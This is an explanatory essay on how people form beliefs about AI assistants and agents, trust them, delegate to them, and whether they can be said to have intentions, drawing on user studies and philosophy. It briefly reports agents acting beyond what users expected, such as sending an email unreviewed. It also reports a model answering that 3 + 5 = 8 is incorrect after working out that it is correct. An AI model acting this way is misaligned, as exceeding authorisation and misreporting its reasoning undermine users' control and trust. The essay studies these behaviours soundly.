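# How people understand, trust and delegate to expert AI assistants

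## From tools to assistants that act for their users

An AI assistant is a computer program that gives people advice, carries out tasks for them, or does both. Many assistants have skills their users lack, such as writing working software, explaining a contract or translating a language the user has never studied. An assistant is called an agent when it carries out a series of actions itself, such as searching files, editing a document and sending an email. How well an assistant serves someone depends partly on its quality and partly on what that person believes about it, because those beliefs shape what they ask of it, what they check and what they leave to it.

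Most software, such as a word processor, is a tool that does nothing until someone uses it. Interface designers call this way of working direct manipulation. As Pattie Maes wrote in *Intelligent Software* (1995), "Nothing happens unless a person gives commands". The user of a tool knows what it is doing because she is controlling it. With an agent, she specifies the result she wants, hands over the task and turns to something else. Allen Milewski and Steven Lewis drew this contrast in *Delegating to Software Agents* (1997) and used ideas from management to explain delegation. A manager who delegates gives someone a task and the authority to carry it out, but remains accountable for the result.

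Under that definition, an assistant that only drafts a letter has a task but no authority to post it. An agent that posts the letter has both, and if the letter offends the recipient, they will complain to the person who signed it. Delegation also takes work, since somebody has to explain the task and check the result. The line between tool and agent is not sharp. An email filter runs unattended for years, but it only follows rules its owner wrote in advance. Maes thought commercial "agents" of this sort barely deserved the name.

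### Consultants and secretaries

In the 1970s researchers tried to put specialists' knowledge directly into programs, which they called expert systems. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan, Stanley Cohen and others built at Stanford University, advised doctors on which drugs to give patients with infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (1984) describes its two main parts, a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base consisted mostly of if-then rules, each of which treated evidence for some facts as evidence for another. To test a conclusion, the engine worked backwards through them. It looked for rules that led to that conclusion, then for ways to establish their conditions, and prompted the doctor for any facts it needed about the patient.

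MYCIN's rules came from infectious-disease physicians, and its designers modelled it on a consultant in that field. It advised on therapy, but the doctor still wrote the prescription. The sample session in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* begins with a notice that the program's purpose is to give such advice, and then turns to questions.

MYCIN gave good advice. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, collected prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases from MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians, a medical student and the patients' own records. Eight specialists from other institutions rated them all without knowing who wrote each one or that any came from a program. They found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of their ratings, against an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford infectious-disease faculty members who took part. The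 comparison was fair, though it covered only ten cases. The team also intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards, but according to *Major Lessons from This Work* (1984), that experiment never took place, and the researchers retired the infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978. So nobody learned whether doctors treating patients on the wards would have followed the advice.

By the 1990s some researchers wanted software that worked more like a secretary than a consultant. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described software agents that handled mail and managed a calendar, learning one user's habits largely by watching that user work. Maes later explained the idea using the example of forwarding any message about a meeting to an administrative assistant. The user could write a rule to do this, or a programmer could supply general facts about offices, such as that assistants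 need to know their bosses' schedules, and leave the software to deduce that it should forward the message. A learning agent instead picks up the pattern from the user's own behaviour and offers to take over the task.

This kind of mail agent was expert in one person's habits rather than in a field like medicine, but it could act on that person's behalf. Maes also suspected that people might find it hard to trust an agent that someone else had instructed, which favoured agents that learned from their owners.

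### What a language model is, and how it becomes an agent

Today's assistants do the work of both a consultant and a secretary, and most of their instruction comes from someone other than the user. They are built on a language model, a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers inside the program until it predicts well across an enormous body of writing. They then train it further, partly on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing the text. The model's ability to handle subjects such as antibiotics or how to address a professor comes from training rather than from rules someone wrote, so neither the developer nor the user has a complete list of its skills.

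A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, which are programs that can search the web, open a file or send a message. The software around the model gives it a description of each tool. When the model's output requests a tool, the software runs that tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a loop of perceiving, reasoning, acting and observing the consequences, which continues until the agent reaches its goal or uses up its budget.

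Definitions of an agent differ in detail. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, requires a system to keep information from one interaction to the next, plan several steps towards a goal set by the user, use outside tools to carry out the plan, and be able to act without the user's approval at every step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines agents more briefly as "systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight". Both definitions allow for actions that the user has not individually approved, which separates an agent from a chatbot that can only reply.

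The separation between answering and acting is much harder to see on the screen. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They note that a single chat window may handle everything from answering a question to acting on websites, so users may not anticipate which requests will have effects in the world. The products also differed in when they asked for approval. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout, whereas Perplexity's browser, Comet, went ahead without asking once the user had started it. Someone used to one of these products could easily have been wrong about what the other would do. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and demonstrations rather than tests, and the details will have changed since.

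### An email to a professor

Suppose a student needs her professor to clarify something about a project, and the background is in meeting notes on her laptop. She asks an agent to read the notes and email the professor. The agent finds the notes, works out what is unclear, writes a message and sends it.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, put 20 computer science undergraduates in nearly this position. The students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The email was one of five everyday tasks, and the agent sent it without first showing a draft. On scales from 1 to 5, the students rated the email task 3.70 for success and 3.10 for trust, on average. They rated their desire for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65, compared with 2.85 when the task was to find a payment deadline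 in a folder of documents. All 20 said the lack of a confirmation step was the riskiest part of the email task.

Saying that the students did not trust the agent with email combines four separate questions: what a user thinks the agent can do, what she thinks it is trying to do, whether she relies on it, and what she authorises it to do.

Her view of what it can do is part of her mental model, her picture of the system's abilities, how it works and how it is likely to behave. She may know that the agent can read her files but not that it can reach her mailbox, and so expect a draft to copy and paste. Or she may know that it can send email but assume that it always checks first. Such gaps appear even in harmless tasks. When Pochampally and colleagues had students ask for a two-day schedule, 8 of the 20 expressed surprise that the agent had also saved a file in their folder.

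The student will probably also have some idea of what the agent is trying to do. She may think it is trying to get her a useful answer, when its behaviour better fits the narrower aim of getting an email sent. Both aims usually lead to the same polite message, but they lead to different ones if the notes contain, say, a teammate's rude remark about the course. An assistant that aimed to serve the student's interests would leave the remark out, while one that aimed to give a complete account of the notes might include it, however well it wrote. The student is attributing an aim to the agent, and people do this whether or not the system has that aim.

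Reliance, by contrast, is something she does. If she lets the message go out without checking the notes herself, she has relied on the agent's reading of them, even if she had doubts and skipped the check only because she had a class in five minutes. She has hardly relied on the agent if she reads the notes and rewrites the message from scratch, however highly she thinks of the agent.

The authorisation boundary is the limit of what a user has agreed, or would agree, that an agent may do. The study shows how hard this boundary can be to locate. The students' written task was to have the agent draft and send an email. One student acknowledged this ("Even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written") but still held that the agent should not have sent it before a person had reviewed it. The wording of the request gave the agent permission, but the student had expected a final chance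 to stop the email from being sent.

Pochampally and colleagues call this kind of dissatisfaction delegation regret, in which the user objects to the agent going further than she would have authorised rather than to a mistake. The students' comments support the idea better than the ratings do. The email task also had the lowest success score of the five, so weaker emails may explain some of the low trust. Every student did the tasks in the same order, which could have affected the ratings. The version of OpenClaw they used sent messages without a preview, so the scores partly reflect that design. The comments do show that a person can ask for an action without regarding the request as final consent.

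The four answers can vary separately. One student may know that the agent can send email, think it is working in her interest and be happy to use its wording, but still refuse to let it send a message. Another may let it send the message, but only after checking every fact against the notes. Researchers who asked the students only how much they trusted the agent could easily miss this difference.

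The professor will hold the student to whatever the message says, and may not know that she didn't write it. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing AI involvement by default, to users or to third parties, for 21 of the 30 products in their index.

### Two sets of beliefs

The agent can be wrong about the student too. To carry out her request, it has to estimate which project she means, how formally she writes to this professor, and whether she wants to see a draft. Calling these estimates beliefs is partly a convenience. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) argues that people attribute mental states to AI systems that do not have them, while the systems build statistical models that predict human behaviour. Whatever the right word is, these estimates guide what the agent does.

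Researchers who study the two sides together use the term "mutual theory of mind". In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), this means that each party has a theory of the other's mind and revises it based on the other's feedback. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024) adds another layer, in which the person has some idea of what the AI knows about her, and the AI has some representation of how she pictures it. The paper uses design fiction, which consists of invented stories about products that might exist. In some of the stories, a mismatch between the two pictures leads to material harm. The stories can show how such a failure would unfold, but not how often one happens.

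In the email case, the student might believe that the agent will show her a draft, so she types a short request without mentioning that she wants to check it. The agent assumes that she wants the message sent, and sends it. Her wrong assumption about the agent has led it to misjudge what she wants. Its misjudgments can then mislead her about what it can do. Annoyed, she adds "ask me first" to everything she types for the next week, including file searches. If the agent keeps a record of her preferences, it may begin to interrupt her over trifles, and she may decide that it can't manage simple jobs alone. Either could have corrected the other early on, but she couldn't see what the agent had inferred about her, and the agent had little to go on except the words she typed.

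## What users believe an assistant can do

People use their mental model of an assistant to predict what it will do. A student may expect her agent to show her a draft before it sends an email, and a lawyer may expect an assistant to summarise a contract correctly but get the case citations wrong. A person's mental model is accurate to the extent that these predictions come true.

An accurate mental model can lower trust. A student who correctly predicts that an agent will send an email without asking may refuse to give it access to her mailbox for that reason. People use their beliefs about an agent's goals to predict what it will do, but they can also make predictions without such beliefs. Someone who thinks an assistant wants to please her will expect it to flatter her, and that prediction may be correct even if she is wrong about the motive.

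People form mental models quickly and mostly without noticing. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020) contrasts these with conceptual models, the accurate accounts that experts develop slowly and deliberately. It cites the design researcher Donald Norman, who observed that mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people value their usefulness more than their accuracy. For example, someone who wrongly thinks that a higher thermostat setting heats a room faster can still use the thermostat to warm the room.

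### Three parts of the picture

Gero and colleagues studied mental models through a word-guessing game in which an AI agent called WordBot gave one-word hints and the player tried to guess its secret word. The researchers knew how WordBot worked inside, but they also had to analyse the hints it gave before they could describe it accurately. Their description has three parts, which they propose using to describe AI systems in general.

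Global behaviour is how the system acts over a whole session. WordBot kept no memory of earlier rounds and rarely changed its hints after a wrong guess. Knowledge distribution is how well the system does on different subjects. 11% of WordBot's hints about food were bad, compared with 35% of its hints about places. Local behaviour is what a single output is like. About one WordBot hint in ten was an antonym, so "cold" could be a hint for "hot". For an agent that handles email, the corresponding questions are whether it stops for approval, which subjects it writes about accurately, and how it is likely to word a given sentence.

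In an online study, 89 people played five or ten rounds and then answered questions about how WordBot worked. The less successful players were more likely to believe that it remembered earlier rounds and adapted to their guesses, but it did neither. The researchers could not assign people to win or lose, so it is unclear whether good mental models led to wins or winning helped people form good models. Playing ten rounds instead of five made no difference to accuracy. Winners and losers also did not differ significantly in their views of which subjects WordBot handled well, perhaps because a few rounds include only a few words about food or places.

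### From one success to the next task

Nobody can try an assistant on everything, so people infer what else it can do from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern of these inferences the human generalization function. It describes how much seeing a system answer one question changes a person's belief that it will answer another correctly. Such inferences are usually sound when applied to human experts. Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do elementary arithmetic, because learning the physics required it, but may or may not know Japanese literature.

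Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary assistants to show how users can misjudge what an assistant can do. One answers every arithmetic question correctly but no other questions. The other answers arithmetic and multivariable calculus questions correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable calculus. On any fixed test, the second assistant does at least as well as the first. Suppose a user correctly works out that the first can only do arithmetic and gives it nothing else. The second seems good at mathematics, so she gives it all three kinds of question in equal numbers. The first assistant then gets every question right, while the second gets a third of its questions wrong.

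In their notation, an assistant's performance in use is

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

where f is the assistant, h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions that are question x, and t is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. An ordinary test fixes the shares in advance. In real use they depend on what the user believes about the assistant, so a more capable assistant can have a higher error rate. The formula gives no credit for the calculus questions that the second assistant answered and the first never received, so a higher error rate need not make it less useful overall. But a user who cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones may well prefer the first.

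Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise from a language model's answers. They asked people to estimate how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them the model's answer to a different question, and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. With most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a change was likely. They trained a small language model to predict when people would change their estimates. It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

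The researchers used this trained predictor as a stand-in for users and compared eight language models. GPT-4, the most capable, fitted people's expectations best if users handed over any question with a better than even chance of success, but worst if they insisted on 99% confidence. The second result deserves some caution because the scores at 99% were very close (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1) and no real users chose questions. The individual failures are easier to interpret. Llama-2, another model of the time, correctly tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle and then failed on an almost identical one. People who had seen the first answer had become more confident that it would get the second right.

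When people judge each other, success on a hard problem is strong evidence of ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence against it. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people apply this rule to AI while keeping the human idea of what is hard, which they call human projection. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. It solved 82%, compared with 67% for the average person, but it was no more likely to solve the problems people found easy than the ones they found hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on the hard ones. Difficulty affected their predictions about half as much as when they predicted another person's answers, so they had allowed for some of the difference between ChatGPT and people, but not all of it.

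In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between giving a problem to a human or to the AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers as chatbots do, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for every problem. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", that share fell to 15%, and the share who found the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. A colour marked each problem as one type or the other, which is help that ordinary users don't have.

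Projection can also make people give up on a good assistant. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, a useless answer about where to install the seat is a mistake a person might also make, while a useless answer about baby food seems bizarre. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents real mistakes of both kinds from a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful. They matched the mistakes so that other parents had rated both kinds equally useless. After the understandable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% after the bizarre ones.

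Today's models are much stronger than the ones in these experiments, but their abilities are still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports that models from several companies still fail tasks that are easy for people. It also notes that benchmarks tend to measure the most a model can do, while many uses depend on the model getting simple tasks right every time. A user who gets one good answer has probably learned less about the model's reliability than she thinks.

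A user also doesn't know where an assistant's weak spots are. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that small changes in wording or formatting can turn a good answer into a bad one, so average quality is a poor guide to how well an assistant will handle any particular request. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes people's bad predictions to abilities that usually accompany skill in humans but that current models often lack. A competent person tends to notice when their work is going wrong and correct it, and observers assume a machine will do the same when they see it produce competent output.

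A later experiment suggests that unevenness may bother people less than this implies. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But it was only slightly lower when the errors were on the simplest diagrams (23 cents) than when they were on the most complex (25 cents), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

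Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unusual pattern of strengths as long as it is clear. For example, people aren't put off by a calculator that excels at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. The pattern in their experiment was easy to spot, and they have not yet tested one that is hard to spot. The bids also covered easy and hard diagrams together, so the average would not show whether people who had learned the pattern bid less for one kind and more for the other.

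### One opinion for many tasks

Most assistants now handle very different tasks through the same text box, which encourages people to form a single opinion of how well an assistant does all of them. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how far people do this in a preregistered experiment (they published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance). The researchers simulated the AI, but the participants were 240 real American adults, who made 7,200 decisions in total.

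Each participant did ten rounds of three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks. In every round, participants answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

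Participants carried their opinions over from one task to the next. Those who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. The lower figure comes from an analysis that accounts for some people being more optimistic in general, which could otherwise look like carry-over. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since a person who has just watched a system fail at grammar has some reason to doubt it on other tasks, unless she knows that someone set its accuracy on each task separately. The carry-over was still misleading in this experiment, as it would be with any assistant that is good at one task and bad at the next.

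Participants were slow to correct these opinions with experience. The researchers compared each change of opinion with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change an opinion. Suppose someone believes the AI is right 60% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen nine of its answers. After one wrong answer, her estimate should fall to 54%. Participants typically moved about half as far, which would leave her at 57%. The researchers worked out how firmly people held their views by asking beforehand what they would think after one more right or wrong answer. This means participants changed their opinions less than their own earlier answers implied.

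People's opinions of the AI strongly predicted whether they let it answer. Among people with the same opinion of the AI, those more confident in their own ability were more likely to answer themselves. The AI's actual accuracy in one task did not improve predictions of participants' starting estimates in the next, once the researchers accounted for what participants believed.

Biswas and colleagues call letting the AI answer "delegation", though it covered one question at a time and gave the AI no authority to act. Their AI was also unusual, since being right 30% of the time on a yes-or-no question is worse than chance. Participants saw the correct answer after every round, which most users don't, so most users may correct their opinions even more slowly.

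### First encounters with Operator and Manus

People who try a commercial agent for the first time often lack even a rough idea of what it does. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 first-time users try OpenAI's Operator and a rival, Manus. They gave each person two of three tasks (planning a holiday, making slides for a talk and budgeting $2,000 for personal development) and allowed 20 minutes for each.

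Some participants had trouble with their first request because they broke the job into steps and typed only the first step, which the agent treated as the whole job. Others worried that a badly worded request would start a long and useless run, a hesitation that Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling". Some also expected too little of the agent. One participant expected to have to supply source material for the slides and was pleased when the agent did the research itself.

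The agents' requests for help also caused confusion. Operator's "Take Over" function let the user control its browser, for example to sign in to Google Slides, and then hand control back. One participant thought Operator was asking her to make the slides herself and complained that "you're throwing the job back at me". Another, watching Manus list everything it was doing, wondered whether it would work faster with the list turned off.

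Fourteen of the 31 users encountered at least one operational error. Operator often froze without an error message, and many users did not realise that anything had failed. Others blamed the website, their own computer's security settings or themselves. This makes it hard for users to learn from experience. Gero and colleagues found that players tended to revise their mental models when something unexpected happened, but users who do not notice a failure have no reason to revise theirs, and those who blame their own computer draw a false conclusion.

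Even so, participants liked the agents, giving them average usability scores of 69 to 91 out of 100 depending on the agent and the task. Novelty probably helped, and the researchers had chosen tasks they knew the agents could do. OpenAI has since built Operator into ChatGPT Agent, so some of the details will have changed. Users can be satisfied with the result and still have little idea of what the agent will do next time. Most of the misunderstandings were about the agent's overall behaviour, such as how much of a job it would take on and what it needed from the user. The students who were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file in their folder made the same kind of mistake.

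### Knowing how it works and still guessing wrong

Explaining to users how assistants work may not help them predict an assistant's mistakes. A user could correctly explain how developers train a language model and how it comes to use tools, yet be no better than a neighbour who knows none of this at picking which of twenty questions her assistant will get wrong.

She understands the assistant's mechanism well but its behaviour poorly. A mental model includes both, and being right about one does not guarantee being right about the other. Her explanation of the mechanism is true of practically every language model, whether or not it would answer a given question correctly, so she can't use it to judge whether hers would.

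Knowing how a system was made can help people predict what it will do well or badly. WordBot's training data contained no pop culture, so anyone who knew that could predict bad hints about film stars. But WordBot could also draw on a database with plenty of information about Paris, including the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. Someone who knew this would have expected better hints for "Paris" than the ones it gave, which were "city", "usa" and "plant". Gero and colleagues concluded that understanding the technology is not enough without also studying what the system does.

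In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining how an AI writing assistant works helps people catch its mistakes. They distinguish a functional mental model, which covers how to use a system, from a structural one, which also covers how it works. They asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with an assistant that suggested the next sentence. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the language model produced suggestions and how the software filtered them. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

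The people who had seen the longer video correctly answered more questions about how the system worked. But they also wrote letters with more errors and accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Rismani and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that understanding the assistant may have made people too ready to rely on it. Participants in both groups noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes, so the groups differed in whether they avoided or corrected them.

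It is safer to conclude that a correct explanation of the assistant did not help people catch its mistakes than that explanations make people careless. Each group had only 24 members, and the analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory. The structural group also had fewer native English speakers (42% against 67%), although language background had no significant effect on how many faulty suggestions people accepted. In the eight-person pilot study, the result went the other way, with errors in 11% of the suggestions the structural group accepted and 22% of those the functional group accepted.

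Catching a mistake is also a different skill from predicting one. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict the actions of an agent that had learned by trial and error. Participants who received two kinds of explanation together needed disproportionate mental effort to absorb them, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group.

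A well-informed user would judge an assistant's abilities better if she had watched that assistant attempt tasks like hers, more than once and in different wordings, and had learned each time whether it was right. She can check this herself when the problem is a spelling mistake or a frozen browser, but she may have no way to check if she is using the assistant because she can't read the contract or write the code.

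## Whether an assistant can be said to have intentions

A user who cannot check an assistant's work can still try to predict it as she would a colleague's, by asking what the assistant is trying to do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance and contrasted it with two others. People who take the physical stance predict what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics, as when they judge where a thrown ball will land. People who take the design stance assume that the thing will work as its makers intended, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. People who take the intentional stance treat the thing as a rational agent and expect it to pursue its desires given its beliefs.

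Predicting a system's behavior from its design is easier but riskier than predicting it from physics, and predicting it from beliefs and desires is easier and riskier still. Anyone who knows what a mercury thermometer is for can predict roughly what it will show on a warm day. At 500 °C that prediction fails, and predicting that the thermometer will be ruined requires physics.

The student whose agent reads her meeting notes and emails her professor can't use the physical stance to predict what it will do, since she would have to calculate the activity of the chips in a data centre. The design stance helps more. If she knows that developers trained the model on ratings of good answers, and that the software sends messages without a preview, she can predict that the email will read well and go out at once, but not what it will say about the project.

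To make an intentional-stance prediction, she first decides to treat the agent as rational. She then works out that, given what it has read, it ought to believe that the notes give no date for the second draft, that a teammate called the course a waste of time, and that the recipient teaches the course. Next she works out what it ought to want given its purpose, which is presumably to get her question answered without embarrassing her. Finally, she predicts that an agent with those beliefs and desires would write politely, ask for the date and leave out the teammate's remark.

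If the email quotes the remark, she misunderstood the agent somehow, but she can't tell how from one email. The agent may have been trying to spare her embarrassment without recognizing that the professor would mind, or it may have been trying to report the notes completely. She could test this by mentioning, before a similar task, that the professor is easily offended. If the agent still passes on such remarks, ignorance of how the professor would react probably doesn't explain the first email.

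### What "intention" can mean

"Intention" can mean a goal that guides behaviour, a plan someone is committed to, or an aim someone is conscious of having. An assistant could have one of these without the others.

A goal guides a system's behaviour if the system adjusts what it does to achieve that goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) tests for this by guaranteeing the outcome in some other way and checking whether the system's behaviour changes. In one example, a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, and it told them to call an emergency number. The advice changed when the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, so they concluded that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance there. The student could run the same test by telling her agent that the professor has already answered the question. The agent should stop if its goal was to get the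 answer, but carry on if its goal was only to send an email.

The philosopher Michael Bratman treats commitment as the main element of intention. A student who intends to spend Saturday on her project, rather than merely wanting to, stops weighing other uses of the day, turns down an invitation and starts working out what she needs from the library. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, doubt that chatbots commit in this way. Developers train them to produce text that scores well on a model of what human raters prefer, and a system can do that without settling on any particular outcome.

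That is a good reason not to assume commitment, but it concerns how chatbots are made more than how they behave afterwards. An agent that writes itself a list of steps has something like a plan, because the list stays in its input and affects each later step. Whether this amounts to commitment depends on whether the agent keeps to the list when a more tempting step turns up, and drops a step once the reason for it has gone.

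When people accuse someone of doing something on purpose, they usually mean that the person had a conscious aim. A student who says that the agent meant to humiliate her is implying that it was aware of what it was doing. Neither the ambulance test nor a list of steps is evidence about whether it was aware. People can act on goals they aren't aware of, so a system could have a goal in the guiding sense without having any conscious aims.

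### The argument for saying yes

The case for taking talk of assistants' intentions literally rests on a view called interpretationism. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. Applied to assistants, the argument has three premises:

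1. The intentional stance predicts what assistants do.
2. No cheaper description, meaning one that takes less information and effort to use, predicts it as well.
3. Having intentions requires nothing more than this.

If all three are true, assistants have intentions. People who reject the conclusion disagree about which premise is false.

#### Does the stance predict what assistants do?

People can predict fairly well how a chatbot will respond to a request for a wedding toast or a recipe for poison by assuming that it is trying to be helpful and harmless. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) contrasts such predictions with guesses about Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways who separately guessed what Wilson wanted would have no reason to agree, because the ball never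 does anything that could correct them. But users who disagree about whether an assistant will refuse a request can make the request and find out.

The objection is that these predictions fail where predictions about a person would hold. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and changed its answer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls this argument the robustness strategy, because its proponents try to show that humanlike behaviour in AI systems fails to generalise as it should.

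Defenders can reply that such failures concern the assistant's abilities or how it describes itself, not its aims. A bad chess player still intends to win. In the experiments by Vafa and colleagues, people misjudged which questions a model would answer correctly, but they may have been right that it was trying to answer them. However, if defenders can blame every failed prediction on a lack of ability, no behaviour will count against the stance. They have to say beforehand what the assistant is aiming at and what it is able to do. If they do, the premise holds for everyday requests, but much less securely for strange ones.

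#### Is there a cheaper description?

Correctly predicting a system's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it is not enough to show that it has them. For example, we can predict that a thermostat will turn on the heating by saying that it believes the room is cold and wants the room to be warm. But someone who knows that a metal strip in the thermostat bends as it cools and closes a switch can make the same prediction without mentioning beliefs or desires.

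In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires is justified when it unites behaviours that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different cues, and no single chemical explanation covers just those occasions. By contrast, one explanation about a metal strip covers everything a thermostat does. An email agent is more like the animal. If the professor's address is missing from the notes, it might search old messages, look at the department's website or ask the student. What these steps have in common is that they all help to get the message to her.

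A more serious rival description is that an assistant is a program that produces text like that in its training data. Critics often say that a language model is "just" predicting the next word, so there is no need to mention aims. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, answers with the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between describing an information-processing system by its purpose, its procedure or its physical parts. A complete description of one kind does not make the others redundant. If it did, a complete account of the student's neurons would show that she never meant to write to her professor.

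Another version of the objection concerns where the behaviour comes from. An assistant that writes "I want to help you" has learned from a great deal of text in which people write such things, and it would probably write the same sentence whether or not it wanted anything. Shevlin accepts this as a reason to distrust what assistants say about their own minds. The objection is less effective against what they do. When an assistant searches for this professor's address, and searches again after the first search fails, its behaviour is harder to explain as repetition of the text it learned from.

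Lederman and Mahowald add the case of a model that invents a name for something and goes on using it. Existing text can't have determined what the new name refers to, and they argue that the simplest explanation attributes an intention to the model. The origin of the training data can also support either side. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) points out that the people who wrote the training text had beliefs and desires, formed intentions from them and then chose their words. A program will predict that text better if it keeps track of what the writers were trying to do.

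The premise therefore holds for only some predictions. The student has no better way to predict what the email will say than the intentional stance. But to predict whether she will see a draft first, it is easier and safer to rely on knowing how the software handles approval. She would be using the wrong stance if she assumed she would see the draft because a considerate assistant would show it to her.

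#### Is that all it takes?

Dennett's *True Believers* describes two opposing views of what it is to have a belief. Realists think that having a particular belief is like having a particular virus, an objective internal fact about which observers can only make good guesses. Interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent, with no further fact inside the person for observers to get wrong. The last premise of the argument depends on the interpretationists being right.

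Jerry Fodor, the best-known realist, held that beliefs are structures in the head that cause behaviour, and that this is why attributing them works so well. On this view, a system without the right structures could behave exactly as if it had intentions and have none. Critics of Dennett imagine a man called Jones with a robot twin that acts just as Jones does but "has not a thought in his head". An interpretationist has to credit both with the same beliefs. Dennett replied that the story is impossible, since anything that behaves like Jones in every way has whatever Jones has, but this will persuade few people who find the robot plausible.

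Dennett also had to explain why intentions are more than an observer's interpretation. *The intentional stance* describes beings so good at physics that they could predict the closing level of the Dow Jones from the movements of particles, without treating a broker as someone who wants to sell. Dennett thought they would miss a real pattern, because a broker can place the same order by telephone, by gesture or on paper, and the particle movements in each case have almost nothing in common. Keeling and Street give the general criterion that a pattern is real if a description that uses it is more efficient than listing every physical detail.

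Researchers can make progress by looking inside the models, as a realist would want. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations that satisfy several philosophical theories of mental content, but leave open whether the models have sufficiently stable dispositions to act. Shevlin suggests that the answer may also depend on how broad a category one is looking for. Insects and vertebrates detect light with different kinds of cell, but biologists say both can see. Human and artificial intentions may be related in a similar way.

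The argument does not fully answer the objection about consciousness, because it does not show that an assistant is aware of its aims. It can establish at most that assistants have goals that guide their behaviour. Shevlin thinks concepts such as nausea are tied to particular bodily mechanisms, while belief and desire depend mostly on patterns of behaviour, which would make them easier to extend to machines. In the Simons Foundation talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which let people discuss the behaviour without first settling whether the states are genuine.

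More behavioural experiments would not resolve this last disagreement, because a realist and an interpretationist can expect the agent to send the same emails. A user who only wants to predict what her agent will do next does not need to resolve it.

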